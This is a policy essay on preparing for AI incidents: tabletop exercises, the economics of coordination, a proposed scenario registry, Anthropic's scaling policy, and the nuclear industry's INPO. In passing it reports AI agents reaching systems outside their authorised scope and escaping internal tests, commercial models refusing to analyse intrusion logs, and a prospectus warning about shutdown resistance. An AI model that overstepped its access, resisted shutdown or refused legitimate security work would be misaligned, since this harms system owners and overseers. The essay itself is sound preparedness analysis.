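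Lucas, who took part in the first exercise, praised CISA's organisation in *Thoughts* and wanted more exercises, but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve in one room. The players included one another's customers, suppliers and competitors. Even government agencies differed, since the justice and defence departments have different powers and want information for different purposes. Lucas suspected that companies already had channels but stayed silent because sharing looked riskier than it was worth. A tabletop exercise can conceal this reluctance, because a company reveals nothing sensitive by sharing invented information. Organisers could make the choice more realistic by privately telling the developer's team that its report will expose an unreleased product, and watching what the team leaves out.

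Lucas also doubted that an AI security incident is very different from an ordinary one, but other participants told Axios that it would need a different playbook. The cases of 2026 partly support both views. Hugging Face found and closed the intrusion into its systems largely as it would have with a human attacker. But commercial models refused to analyse its logs, and for days neither company knew whose agents were responsible. Exercises should concentrate on these differences and leave the rest to normal cyber drills.

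CISA's page for the series lists only these two exercises. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that in October 2026 the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said another tabletop programme was nearly ready, but that it is meant to help infrastructure operators isolate damaged systems and restore services after any cyber attack. CISA was also missing from the White House's new AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concerns that the group might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. Many of the contacts from 2024 are probably wrong by now unless somebody has kept them up to date.

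### RAND's exercises with European officials

CISA's players represented their own organisations, whereas RAND, an American research institute, asked officials to play their political superiors. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing members of a cabinet. RAND's European branch developed the sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

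The crisis concerned FlowGPT, an imaginary frontier model whose developer had received public money and political support. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyber attacks. In the first of two turns, the cabinet could pressure the developer, though it would have to admit that the government had backed the wrong company. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards. The government then had no company to pressure, because anyone could run the new model on their own machines.

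The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model independently, so they depended throughout on what the developer chose to tell them and on its own risk assessment, even though it had the most to lose. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and procurement to obtain more information. This would work on a national champion that wants more grants, but not on a foreign company that has never sought one or on the anonymous users of an open model.

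Players also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding to them. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance, an earlier review of which critical systems were most exposed, and international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiating during the crisis was too slow. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general public warning.

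These findings partly reflect the scenario. RAND wrote a story in which the developer held the information and the state had an awkward stake in it, and the players found both facts troublesome. All the players were officials, so the sessions could not show what a real developer's lawyers would have released under pressure. Still, similar problems appeared in all three sessions, and the Medicare breach later put a real government in much the same position, with a vulnerable portal and only OpenAI's account of what the agent had done. A fourth session that included developers would be more informative than another with only officials.

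Repeating a scenario helps to separate the weaknesses of a plan from the habits of one group. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an American exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, each time with a simulated committee of the president's most senior security advisers. One committee may overlook something because of who was in the room, but if all four overlook it, the next real committee probably will too.

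Other recent exercises had different aims. The US Army brought 14 executives to the Pentagon for an exercise in April 2026, mainly to speed up its adoption of AI for cyber defence (Jamison, 2026, *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders*). In a war game for members of Congress, an AI agent planned attacks on freight railways and ports, according to EIN Presswire. Neither exercise rehearsed an accident caused by a developer's own model, so neither should count as preparation for one.

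### What the AI companies rehearse

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately discussing what would happen after a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that cut off electricity, water or banking. Several people in the industry thought a major incident could come within six to twelve months. According to NDTV's account of the Axios report, the scenarios included a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test.

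An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams work through scenarios. The report describes Anthropic's executives as discussing and planning, which doesn't show that they have held a drill. Much of the planning concerns how the public and politicians would react, and how the companies might influence the laws that follow.

A company can reasonably prepare for this, since somebody will have to answer questions in a parliament or on television. But such preparation does not show that an engineer at OpenAI could reach the right person at a hospital or a rival developer during the first hour. The report does not indicate that the companies rehearse with one another, or with deployers, evaluators or governments. They may do so privately, in which case they could reassure others by describing who took part and what they fixed afterwards, without revealing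 the scenario.

### How many countries rehearse together

Governments have also done little of this jointly, as far as public records show. The readiness assessment by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which the World Internet Conference published in November 2026, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators. One indicator covers cross-border warnings, the sharing of cases and joint exercises. For each country, researchers looked for four facts:

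- its national computer emergency team belongs to an international network;
- it has an agreement with another country on sharing risk information that explicitly covers AI;
- it has issued AI warnings or guidance jointly with a foreign institution since 2024;
- it has taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024.

A country that has taken part in an exercise and has both an agreement and joint guidance is in the top tier, S. One that has taken part in an exercise and has either an agreement or joint guidance is in tier A. Any one of the three is enough for tier B, and network membership alone gives tier C. The assessment describes S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Seven of the 24 countries reached those tiers for warning each other and rehearsing, while 14 reached them for taking part in international AI bodies and standards work.

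A country must have taken part in an exercise to reach either of the top two tiers. The other 17 countries therefore either have no multinational AI exercise on record or have one but no accompanying agreement or joint guidance. The tiers also have strict cutoffs, so a country that shares information every week but has never joined an exercise gets a B.

The researchers used public evidence up to 31 August 2026 and recorded "no" whenever they found nothing. Governments often keep security exercises secret, so the true number is probably higher. The researchers also chose countries partly because information about them was available, and they warn against extending the results to other countries. More fundamentally, a country can meet the indicator by holding any exercise, whatever its subject and whether or not anyone fixed anything afterwards. As one model, the researchers suggest Polaris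 II, an exercise that the World Health Organization held in April 2026. Several countries used it to practise sharing information and mobilising staff during an outbreak.

### Confidence and performance

People usually feel better prepared after an exercise, but it is harder to show that they are. *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu et al., 2004) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that drills can help hospital staff learn disaster procedures, but that the evidence was limited and more rigorous studies were needed. *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) mapped the later literature. It found that participants generally reported more knowledge and confidence and that exercises exposed gaps in plans, but it found little evidence about performance in later emergencies.

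The bombing of Manchester Arena in May 2017, which killed 22 people, shows why the difference matters. Skryabina's team later questioned health staff who had responded, and those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared for it. The public inquiry examined what the emergency services did and found that fire crews reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. The police officer responsible for informing the other services was overwhelmed, a risk police already knew about, partly from exercises. Both findings can be true because they concern different services, but a survey of confidence would not have revealed the delay.

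The effects of practice have been measured better in fields where emergencies are frequent. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, midwives and doctors used a mannequin to practise delivering babies whose shoulders get stuck. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that injuries to babies in such births fell from 30 in 324 cases (9.3%) to 6 in 262 (2.3%) after the training became compulsory. Other changes at the hospital may have contributed, and it is much easier to train one team in a physical technique than to train five companies with separate legal teams. The result is still good evidence that practice can improve what people do, as well as how they feel about it.

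There are too few AI incidents to compare those before an exercise with those after it, but the parties can measure intermediate steps, such as how many minutes pass before the freight company gets a call, or whether an engineer can recover the machine's memory. If an unannounced test call takes 70 minutes in January and 25 in October, something has improved, regardless of what staff say in a questionnaire. The organisers should vary the scenario, because otherwise people may only be getting better at that one.

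The best-known recurring joint exercise is GridEx, in which North American utilities respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has run it every two years since 2011. In 2023 about 15,000 people from some 250 organisations took part. Utilities play from their own sites over two days and adapt the common scenario to their own equipment, while senior executives and officials hold a separate tabletop exercise on decisions that no single utility can make.

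GridEx has led to at least one lasting arrangement, a programme through which utilities lend each other cybersecurity experts in an emergency. The industry set it up after the 2015 exercise and attacks on Ukraine's grid. Attendance figures, however, are a poor guide to performance. The North American grid has not faced a coordinated attack on the scale of the scenarios, and utilities that volunteer may be better prepared to begin with. The series is good evidence that hundreds of organisations, many with little money to spare, can rehearse together repeatedly, but much weaker evidence that these rehearsals would help the grid recover faster.

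### Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus

An exercise can also identify the right problem but change very little. In July 2004, about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. In the scenario, more than a million people evacuated and over 60,000 died. Planners knew that roughly 100,000 residents had no car. The officials drafted plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, but did not finish the transport plan.

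Hurricane Katrina arrived thirteen months later. A US Senate committee found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had cancelled follow-up sessions because it lacked about $15,000 for travel, though some work resumed in the summer of 2005. Louisiana's transport department had become responsible for evacuation transport that April and had made no preparations. Rescuers did use one idea from the exercise, taking people by boat or helicopter to the nearest high ground and then moving them on. Many waited there for days because there were no buses.

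Britain had more time to prepare. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons, including the need for more capacity in social care. The government kept the report confidential until October 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, officials had completed work on only eight of the lessons, having moved staff and money to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

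Even if the British government had fully implemented the lessons from Cygnus, a large gap would have remained, because the exercise began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic and mostly tested how to cope with huge numbers of sick people. It did not test how to stop the disease from spreading. Alice, a smaller exercise earlier that year, involved a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but the government did not act adequately on those either.

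A simple model shows how much the neglect matters. Let d be the chance that an exercise reveals a given weakness, and r the chance that somebody repairs it once they know. If no new weaknesses appear and the exercises are independent, the share that remains after n exercises is

(1 − dr)^n.

Suppose a plan has ten weaknesses, each exercise has a 50% chance of revealing each one, and people repair only 20% of what they find. After three exercises, about 7.3 weaknesses remain. Using far more realistic exercises that reveal 90% of weaknesses would reduce this to 5.5, while repairing 90% of the original exercises' findings would reduce it to 1.7. Organisers who already find more weaknesses than they repair should therefore spend additional money on repairs before making their exercises more realistic.

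### What would make the findings binding

Pam and Cygnus both produced written records, but nobody would have got into trouble for failing to act on them. The power industry has a partial remedy in a compulsory NERC standard, which requires utilities with important control systems to test their plans for cyber incidents at least every 15 months. They then have 90 days to record the lessons, update the plan and tell everyone with a role in it about the changes. But each utility writes its own list of lessons, so it can leave out one that would be expensive to act on.

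The rule for American nuclear plants is stricter. Every two years, each plant's operator and the surrounding state and local authorities rehearse an accident together while FEMA assesses the response outside the plant. If FEMA finds a serious failure, the authorities normally have 120 days to correct it and show that they have. If they don't, FEMA can withdraw its assurance that the plans would protect the public, and the nuclear regulator can ultimately order the plant to shut down. The operator therefore has a strong interest in helping local authorities prepare, for example by helping a poor county buy radios.

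The recommendations of Britain's COVID-19 Inquiry rely more on publicity. In 2024 it called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a public report within three months of any emergency exercise, and an action plan within six. It also recommended keeping all the reports in one online archive. With such an archive, a newspaper or an opposition politician could have seen in 2019 that most of the lessons from 2016 had not been fully acted on. A public list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers, but an entry can show that a serious weakness is overdue for repair without describing it.

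No regulator has this power over rehearsals between AI companies, so for now the companies would have to use their contracts. The annex could give every finding a named owner and a deadline, and delay the next test until the most serious repairs have passed a retest. The software company wants its test finished so it can sign its large contract, which would put useful pressure on all three parties. An outsider should decide which findings are serious, because otherwise the developer, as the largest party, may persuade the others that its own failures were minor.

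Penalties also give people a reason to hide failures. If a bad result delays a product, managers will ask for an easier scenario, rehearse the answers beforehand and send their best engineer on the day. Mistakes made during exercises that test something new should therefore carry no penalty. Penalties should apply to overdue repairs and to failing a short, standard test that nobody can prepare for. In the freight company's case, the test could be a call to the developer's emergency number on a Friday night in the following quarter, at an hour only the controller knows.

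## Why organisations prepare too little, and whether advance commitments help

The developer has to pay an engineer to answer that Friday night call, but the freight company gets most of the benefit of a quick answer. The earlier cost model left out this problem because it assumed that all the organisations shared one budget.

### What the paying firm gets back

In that model, preparation is worthwhile if it reduces the expected yearly loss, p(L0 − L1), by more than its yearly cost, C. But a firm that bears only a share s of the loss gains by preparing only if

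s·p(L0 − L1) > C.

With the earlier numbers (a 10% yearly chance of losing $50 million, or $20 million with preparation), spending $1 million a year on preparation reduces society's expected loss by $3 million a year. If the developer bears only 20% of the loss, through damages and lost customers, it saves $600,000 by spending $1 million, so it does not prepare. Preparing saves the developer money only if its share of the loss is more than C / [p(L0 − L1)], which here is one third.

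The firms could get around this by sharing the cost. If the developer, the software company and the evaluator each bear 30% of the loss, each saves $900,000 a year, so none of them would pay the whole $1 million alone. If they split it equally, each pays about $333,000 and all three gain, although each would still prefer the other two to pay.

Preparation also demands more of a company than an engineer's wages. Mengesha points out that a company loses some of its bargaining power over regulators and competitors when it replaces vague plans with exact triggers. It must also decide where to set them, because a trigger that goes off too easily damages the company's credibility, and one set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Somebody must then keep watching the indicators, or the system will decline into occasional checks that don't warn anyone.

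### Free-riding and assurance

Two companies may both fail to prepare, for different reasons. Suppose each can fund a team that looks for mistakes in widely used test files and publishes warnings. Each year, a team costs the company that funds it $3 million and saves each of the two companies $2 million. The table gives each company's yearly gain in millions of dollars.

| Free-riding | B funds a team | B does not |
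|---|---|---|
| A funds a team | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −1, B: 2 |
| A does not | A: 2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A is $1 million better off without a team, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so neither funds one, although both would be better off if they both did. This is free-riding, and game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the two companies are considering an emergency line between their engineers. Staffing it costs each company $3 million a year. The line saves each of them $5 million if both staff it, and nothing if only one does, because nobody answers at the other end.

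| Assurance | B staffs the line | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A staffs the line | A: 2, B: 2 | A: −3, B: 0 |
| A does not | A: 0, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Here A wants to staff the line only if B will too. Staffing it costs A $3 million and brings an expected saving of $5 million only if B does the same, so A needs to be more than 60% sure that B will. Two companies that both want the line can therefore end up without one because each doubts the other.

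Talking can solve the assurance problem. If B says it will staff the line and A believes it, A will staff its own end, and B then has good reason to do as it said. In the free-riding case, B wants A to fund a team whether or not B funds one, so B would promise to fund one even if it didn't intend to. Even if A believed the promise, A would save $1 million by doing nothing.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talk can be uninformative even in an assurance problem. Suppose A gains $1 million whenever B spends money on a line that A does not answer. A still prefers a working line, which is worth $2 million to it. But if A has already decided not to staff its end, it has a reason to tell B that it will. A pause in training resembles this case more than an emergency line does, because a developer that promises to pause and then carries on may win customers from those that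 kept their word.

### Cooperation near an uncertain threshold

Fear of a common disaster can turn a free-riding problem into an assurance problem. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. If the group contributed at least 150 chips, it avoided a catastrophe that cost every member €15. Players could first propose a target and pledge a contribution, but the pledges were not binding. When players knew the threshold, most groups avoided the catastrophe. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

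Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), varied the width of that range. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrower than a certain width, and almost never did when it was wider.

The payoffs in the first experiment suggest why such a line would exist. Suppose a group is about to contribute just enough to reach the top of the range, and one player considers keeping one of her more valuable chips. The chip is worth €1 to her if she keeps it, but contributing it would pay every player, including her, 5 cents, so she gains 95 cents by keeping it. If the range is w chips wide, keeping it also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, which costs her an expected €15/w. These amounts are equal when w is about 16. With a range of 10 chips, she would lose an expected €1.50 to gain 95 cents, so she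 contributes. With a range of 100, the expected loss is only 15 cents, so she keeps the chip.

Mengesha cites the 2014 experiment as evidence that cooperation collapses when people are unsure where a threshold lies or what crossing it would do. This claim is broader than the findings, since groups coped with a narrow range of possible thresholds and with an uncertain loss. He also attributes the collapse to players' doubts about one another, but with a range of 100 chips, a player gains by holding back even if she is certain that the other nine will contribute. If companies are as unsure about where AI becomes dangerous as those groups were about their threshold, showing each other their plans would not be enough, and they would also need better measurements or different payoffs.

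However, the players were students who had equal stakes and faced a single threshold, whereas AI companies are few and can watch one another for years. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which conditions make cooperation harder than about how often companies would fail.

### What talking achieved in the laboratory

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested the effect of communication in a game similar to the emergency line. Students played in groups of eleven, with a new anonymous partner each round. In one game, a player could choose a safe option worth 800 points whatever the partner did, or a risky one worth 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option had the higher expected score only if the partner was more than 80% likely to choose it too.

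Without messages, none of the 165 pairings in the later rounds reached the better outcome. When one player could announce a non-binding intention, 53% of pairings reached it, and when both could, 91% did. In other games, which had an extra option that tempted players to cooperate at their own expense, two-way messages did not always reduce the number of failures.

A published safety policy is like the version of the experiment in which only one player makes an announcement, and Mengesha's proposed exchange of notes is like the version in which both do. The experiment therefore gives his proposal some support where the problem is assurance. But the students played in pairs and knew the payoffs exactly, and a player who chose the safe option had nothing to gain by misleading the other. Assurance is also harder with more participants. Suppose an emergency network works only if all six members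 staff it, and each is 90% likely to do so. For any one member, the chance that the other five will all staff it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, just below the 60% a company needed in the table above.

### How the Scenario Response Registry would work

Mengesha proposes organising the exchange through a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would maintain. An independent technical panel with rotating members would first choose a library of scenarios, some technical, some about security and some about social or economic harm. The registry would collect plans for failures that have not happened yet, whereas the registers that industrial companies have long kept list known hazards.

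AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file their plans. Mengesha reduces each plan to a trigger ("if"), an action ("then") and the resources set aside for it ("with"). The authority would date the filings and keep them in a standard format so that people could compare them. Its staff would look for gaps and overlaps, score the plans and suggest changes. Drills and real incidents would show which plans failed, and the panel would revise the scenarios accordingly.

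The scenario for the invented incident might read: "During a test, an agent enters a computer system whose owner did not agree to take part." The table shows a sample of the filings, with a column for what each organisation expects of the others.

| Filed by | If | Then | With | Expects from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | An agent reaches a system outside the agreed list | Stop the run, suspend the machine with its memory intact, call the owner within 30 minutes | An incident lead on call at all hours | The cloud provider keeps the suspended machine for seven days |
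| Developer | An evaluator reports such an entry and gives the times of the logins | Suspend the test's key within 15 minutes, check other customers for the same behaviour within a day | Two on-call engineers | The evaluator sends the transcript within an hour |
| Cloud provider | A customer reports that a rented machine has entered an outsider's system | Cut the machine off from the internet | A staffed emergency desk | The customer copies its own evidence, because the provider deletes suspended machines after 24 hours |

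Each plan is reasonable on its own, but if everyone followed theirs, the evidence would be lost by Saturday night. Comparing the plans would show this, and would also show that nobody has planned to warn other evaluators about the wrong address. The three-party annex would not prevent the loss of evidence, because the cloud provider never signed it.

Mengesha also wants organisations to disclose their reasoning. The developer could add that it will suspend a test's key on a single report because a false alarm would do little harm, but wants a second source before suspending a paying customer's whole account. The evaluator would then know to send evidence from a second source if the agent turned up at other customers.

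### Rewards and bonds

Exchanging plans does not remove the reason to free-ride, so Mengesha also proposes incentives. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to publicly owned computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would forfeit if a trigger occurred and they did not act. Scores would change over time and affect how often auditors visited a company and how much capital it had to hold.

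In the free-riding table, a company gains $1 million by not funding its team. If it forfeits a bond of more than $1 million whenever it breaks its promise, funding the team becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. The bond has to be larger if breaches often go unnoticed. If the authority discovers only a quarter of them, the bond must exceed $4 million, because 0.25 × $4 million = $1 million.

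A bond also gives companies a reason to file weak promises. A developer that promises to suspend a key within 15 minutes could lose its bond by missing that deadline once, so it is safer to promise to "review the situation promptly", which would never put the bond at risk. The authority would have to reward precise plans enough to offset the added risk of losing the bond. It would also need a way to establish that the trigger occurred, which in a case like the Medicare breach might depend on the developer's own logs.

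### Objections to the registry

Critics of voluntary promises will object that nothing binds organisations to what they file. Mengesha accepts that no arrangement can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice, as countries still do under the International Health Regulations. A minimum version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. Mengesha's argument is persuasive for filings about contacts and evidence, where hardly anyone gains by lying, but much weaker for a promise to hold back a finished model.

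Some plans would help an attacker. If everyone knew that a developer suspends keys after a single report from an evaluator, somebody could shut down a competitor's tests by forging a report. Mengesha would publish the scenarios widely but restrict the plans to the authority and the organisations that need them. The freight company wouldn't see the plans, so whoever calls its night manager would have to explain the arrangement.

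Mengesha acknowledges that a registry could create false confidence, and that some organisations would file detailed plans they had neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Clarke found the same problem in oil spill plans. Mengesha proposes regular reviews and treating each filing as something to learn from. Drills could serve this purpose if the authority used them to correct the scores. For example, a cloud provider that claims to have a staffed emergency desk should lose points if nobody answers during a drill.

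Companies might also capture the panel and keep awkward scenarios out of the library, or officials might add scenarios to extend their own powers. Rotating the panel's members helps with both, though a small field may have few qualified people who have never worked for a developer.

If only some organisations join, Mengesha thinks they still benefit from knowing one another's plans. He expects worldwide agreement to be unrealistic and would begin with national registries, groups of companies or arrangements between two countries, using compatible formats so they could be linked later. He cites the 1992 experiment as evidence that willing members benefit, but both players in every pair took part, so it could not test what happens when somebody stays out. Partial membership would work well for the stray login, because the developer and the evaluator can follow their plans whether or not a rival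 has filed any. In a pause, however, one large developer outside the registry could change what everybody else is willing to do.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic once promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which a developer that stopped while others continued with weak safeguards would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful companies to set the pace.

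The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite does not see this as an assurance problem, in which Anthropic would pause if it were sure the others would, although it sounds like one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay giving personal views, the employee does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem or find it plausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too. The employee adds that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies. METR's original proposal suggested a clause letting a developer continue if others' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

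A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original text read as an unconditional promise, so moving to a conditional one was a massive change. The essay accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression. For coordination, the impression matters as much as the exact wording, because a government or competitor that had planned around an Anthropic pause would have had to redo its plans.

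The old promise had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says it led the company to build stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others to act, but this mostly did not happen. Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but it could not establish that they had crossed them. Its biological tests, for example, could no longer show that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. A company in that position has the same difficulty as the groups that did not know how many chips they needed.

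Anthropic's firmest promise in its current policy covers a case where keeping it would require relatively little sacrifice. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions apply. A competitor could supply some of that information by showing what safeguards it has, which is another reason to exchange plans.

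Conditions can also have the wrong effect, relaxing a commitment when the danger has grown. Mengesha considers an earlier Anthropic provision the right kind of mechanism because it was conditional and public, but it allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without having them.

### What Anthropic activated in November

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The policy defines this as a doubling of the rate of progress, with automated research plausibly contributing a substantial part. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision that the threshold had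 been met on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress.

Acting on a forecast makes sense, because a company that waits for proof of acceleration may get it only after the research is finished. The measured speed-up in progress was also close to the policy's threshold of a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 by mid-July from Anthropic's unredacted figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence for it.

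*AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of market debut* (Financial Times, 2026) described the step as activating part of the policy. The measures attached to this threshold are ambitious security research; central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour; systematic tests of how Claude behaves; and internal testing that outperforms the company's paid outside testers at breaking its safeguards. Anthropic must also report on all of these measures, subject to outside review, but none of them is a pause.

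Some of this work had started or finished long before. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, according to its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), and had completed the internal testing goal on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The most important new duty may be outside review, which is required when a risk report covers a model past this threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. If the company expects only future models to qualify, that duty may not take effect until one exists.

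The measures do not specify what any other organisation should do. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages two days later, so a competitor would have had to read an amended share prospectus to learn of the decision. A registry entry for the same trigger would have listed whom Anthropic would tell and what it hoped they would do.

Anthropic did then slow down, although no promise clearly required it to. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a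 few months apart. With a gap that small, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow, so its promise about what it would do when in the lead probably did not apply.

A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had interpreted Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone. The delay suggests that a company may do more than it has promised, but nobody else could have planned for the delay.

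### Changing the payoffs

Amodei thinks competition can reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. In the model, this adds a private benefit that a company gets whether or not an accident happens. The evidence is his own account, though, and recruits are more likely to have heard of a delayed model than of a well-staffed emergency line.

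Liability raises s directly, by making a firm pay for harm to others. If courts made the developer in the first example pay half the loss rather than a fifth, preparation would save it $1.5 million a year and it would spend the $1 million. But a victim has to discover the intrusion and prove who caused it. Liability also works badly for small firms. Suppose the evaluator is legally responsible for all the damage but owns only $5 million. Reducing the damage from $50 million to $20 million saves it nothing, because it loses $5 million either way. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Stricter liability would make legal protection for prompt warnings more important.

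Compulsory insurance would help get small firms to prepare, because they pay the premium before anything goes wrong. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges its expected value, the premium is $5 million a year for an unprepared firm and $2 million for a prepared one. The $3 million discount is reason enough to spend $1 million on preparation. This works only if the insurer can tell prepared firms from unprepared ones. If it charges both the same premium, firms have less reason to prepare than they would without insurance, because the insurer bears the whole loss.

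Insurers would also need rough estimates of p and L0. Pravda.Ru's *Anthropic S-1 Warns of AI Existential Risks and Shutdown Resistance* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance market has too little expertise and capacity to cover catastrophic AI losses, because there is no history to go by. Nuclear operators, who also face rare and enormous losses, partly insure one another. Insurance for stray logins is more promising, since insurers already cover ordinary computer intrusions and can ask organisations when they last held a drill.

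A buyer can avoid the problem of estimating losses by making preparation a condition of the contract. A firm then prepares if

s·p(L0 − L1) + V > C,

where V is the yearly profit it would lose without the contract. The developer that bore 20% of the loss was $400,000 a year short of a reason to prepare, so any government contract with a larger profit than that would be enough. The government needs no new law on damages and does not have to wait for an accident. It does have to check that the emergency line works, and it has no hold over a developer that does not want its business.

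Private customers can impose the same condition. The software company could refuse to hire an evaluator without a night-time incident lead, and ask its developer for a phone number that somebody answers. But it bears only part of the loss and wants to finish the test quickly. Unless its own customers or insurer ask about night-time cover, it may well choose an evaluator that charges less because it has no night shift.

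## Standing bodies that keep coordination going

The software company can contractually require its evaluator to have someone on call at night, but it won't learn from the contract if the incident lead later resigns. A standing body, a permanent organisation with its own staff and funds, can keep checking such things between incidents. Nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation have bodies that the AI industry could partly copy, and companies and governments have set up or proposed several for AI.

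### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, but noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. No warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island. When a relief valve stuck open there eighteen months later, they made the same mistake and left the valve open for more than two hours. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly so that operators at every plant would learn about a near miss at any one of them.

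Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. Plants report faults to it, and its analysts decide which could recur elsewhere and tell operators what to change. INPO's reviewers later check whether each plant has made the change.

INPO reviews each plant about every two years. A team of around 20 people, some borrowed from other plants, spends roughly two weeks watching control-room crews, following maintenance jobs and questioning managers. INPO's standards are stricter than the law requires. It grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of the other companies at a yearly meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing.

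A poor grade also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the electricity companies own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. The grades give it a way to tell prepared firms from unprepared ones, which the insurers of AI companies lack.

The political scientist Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry, which gave each a stake in how the others ran theirs. Rees did not think peer pressure was enough, and his main example was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO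 then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the president and the chairman soon left. It took a regulator with the power to close the plant to make the owner act on weaknesses INPO already knew about.

Peach Bottom also shows how slowly such a body gains influence. INPO was more than seven years old at the time of the shutdown.

Confidentiality helps plants be frank, but it keeps the public from judging INPO's work. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

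### How much credit INPO deserves

A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output around 1980, and about 90% from the early 2000s. No American power reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979.

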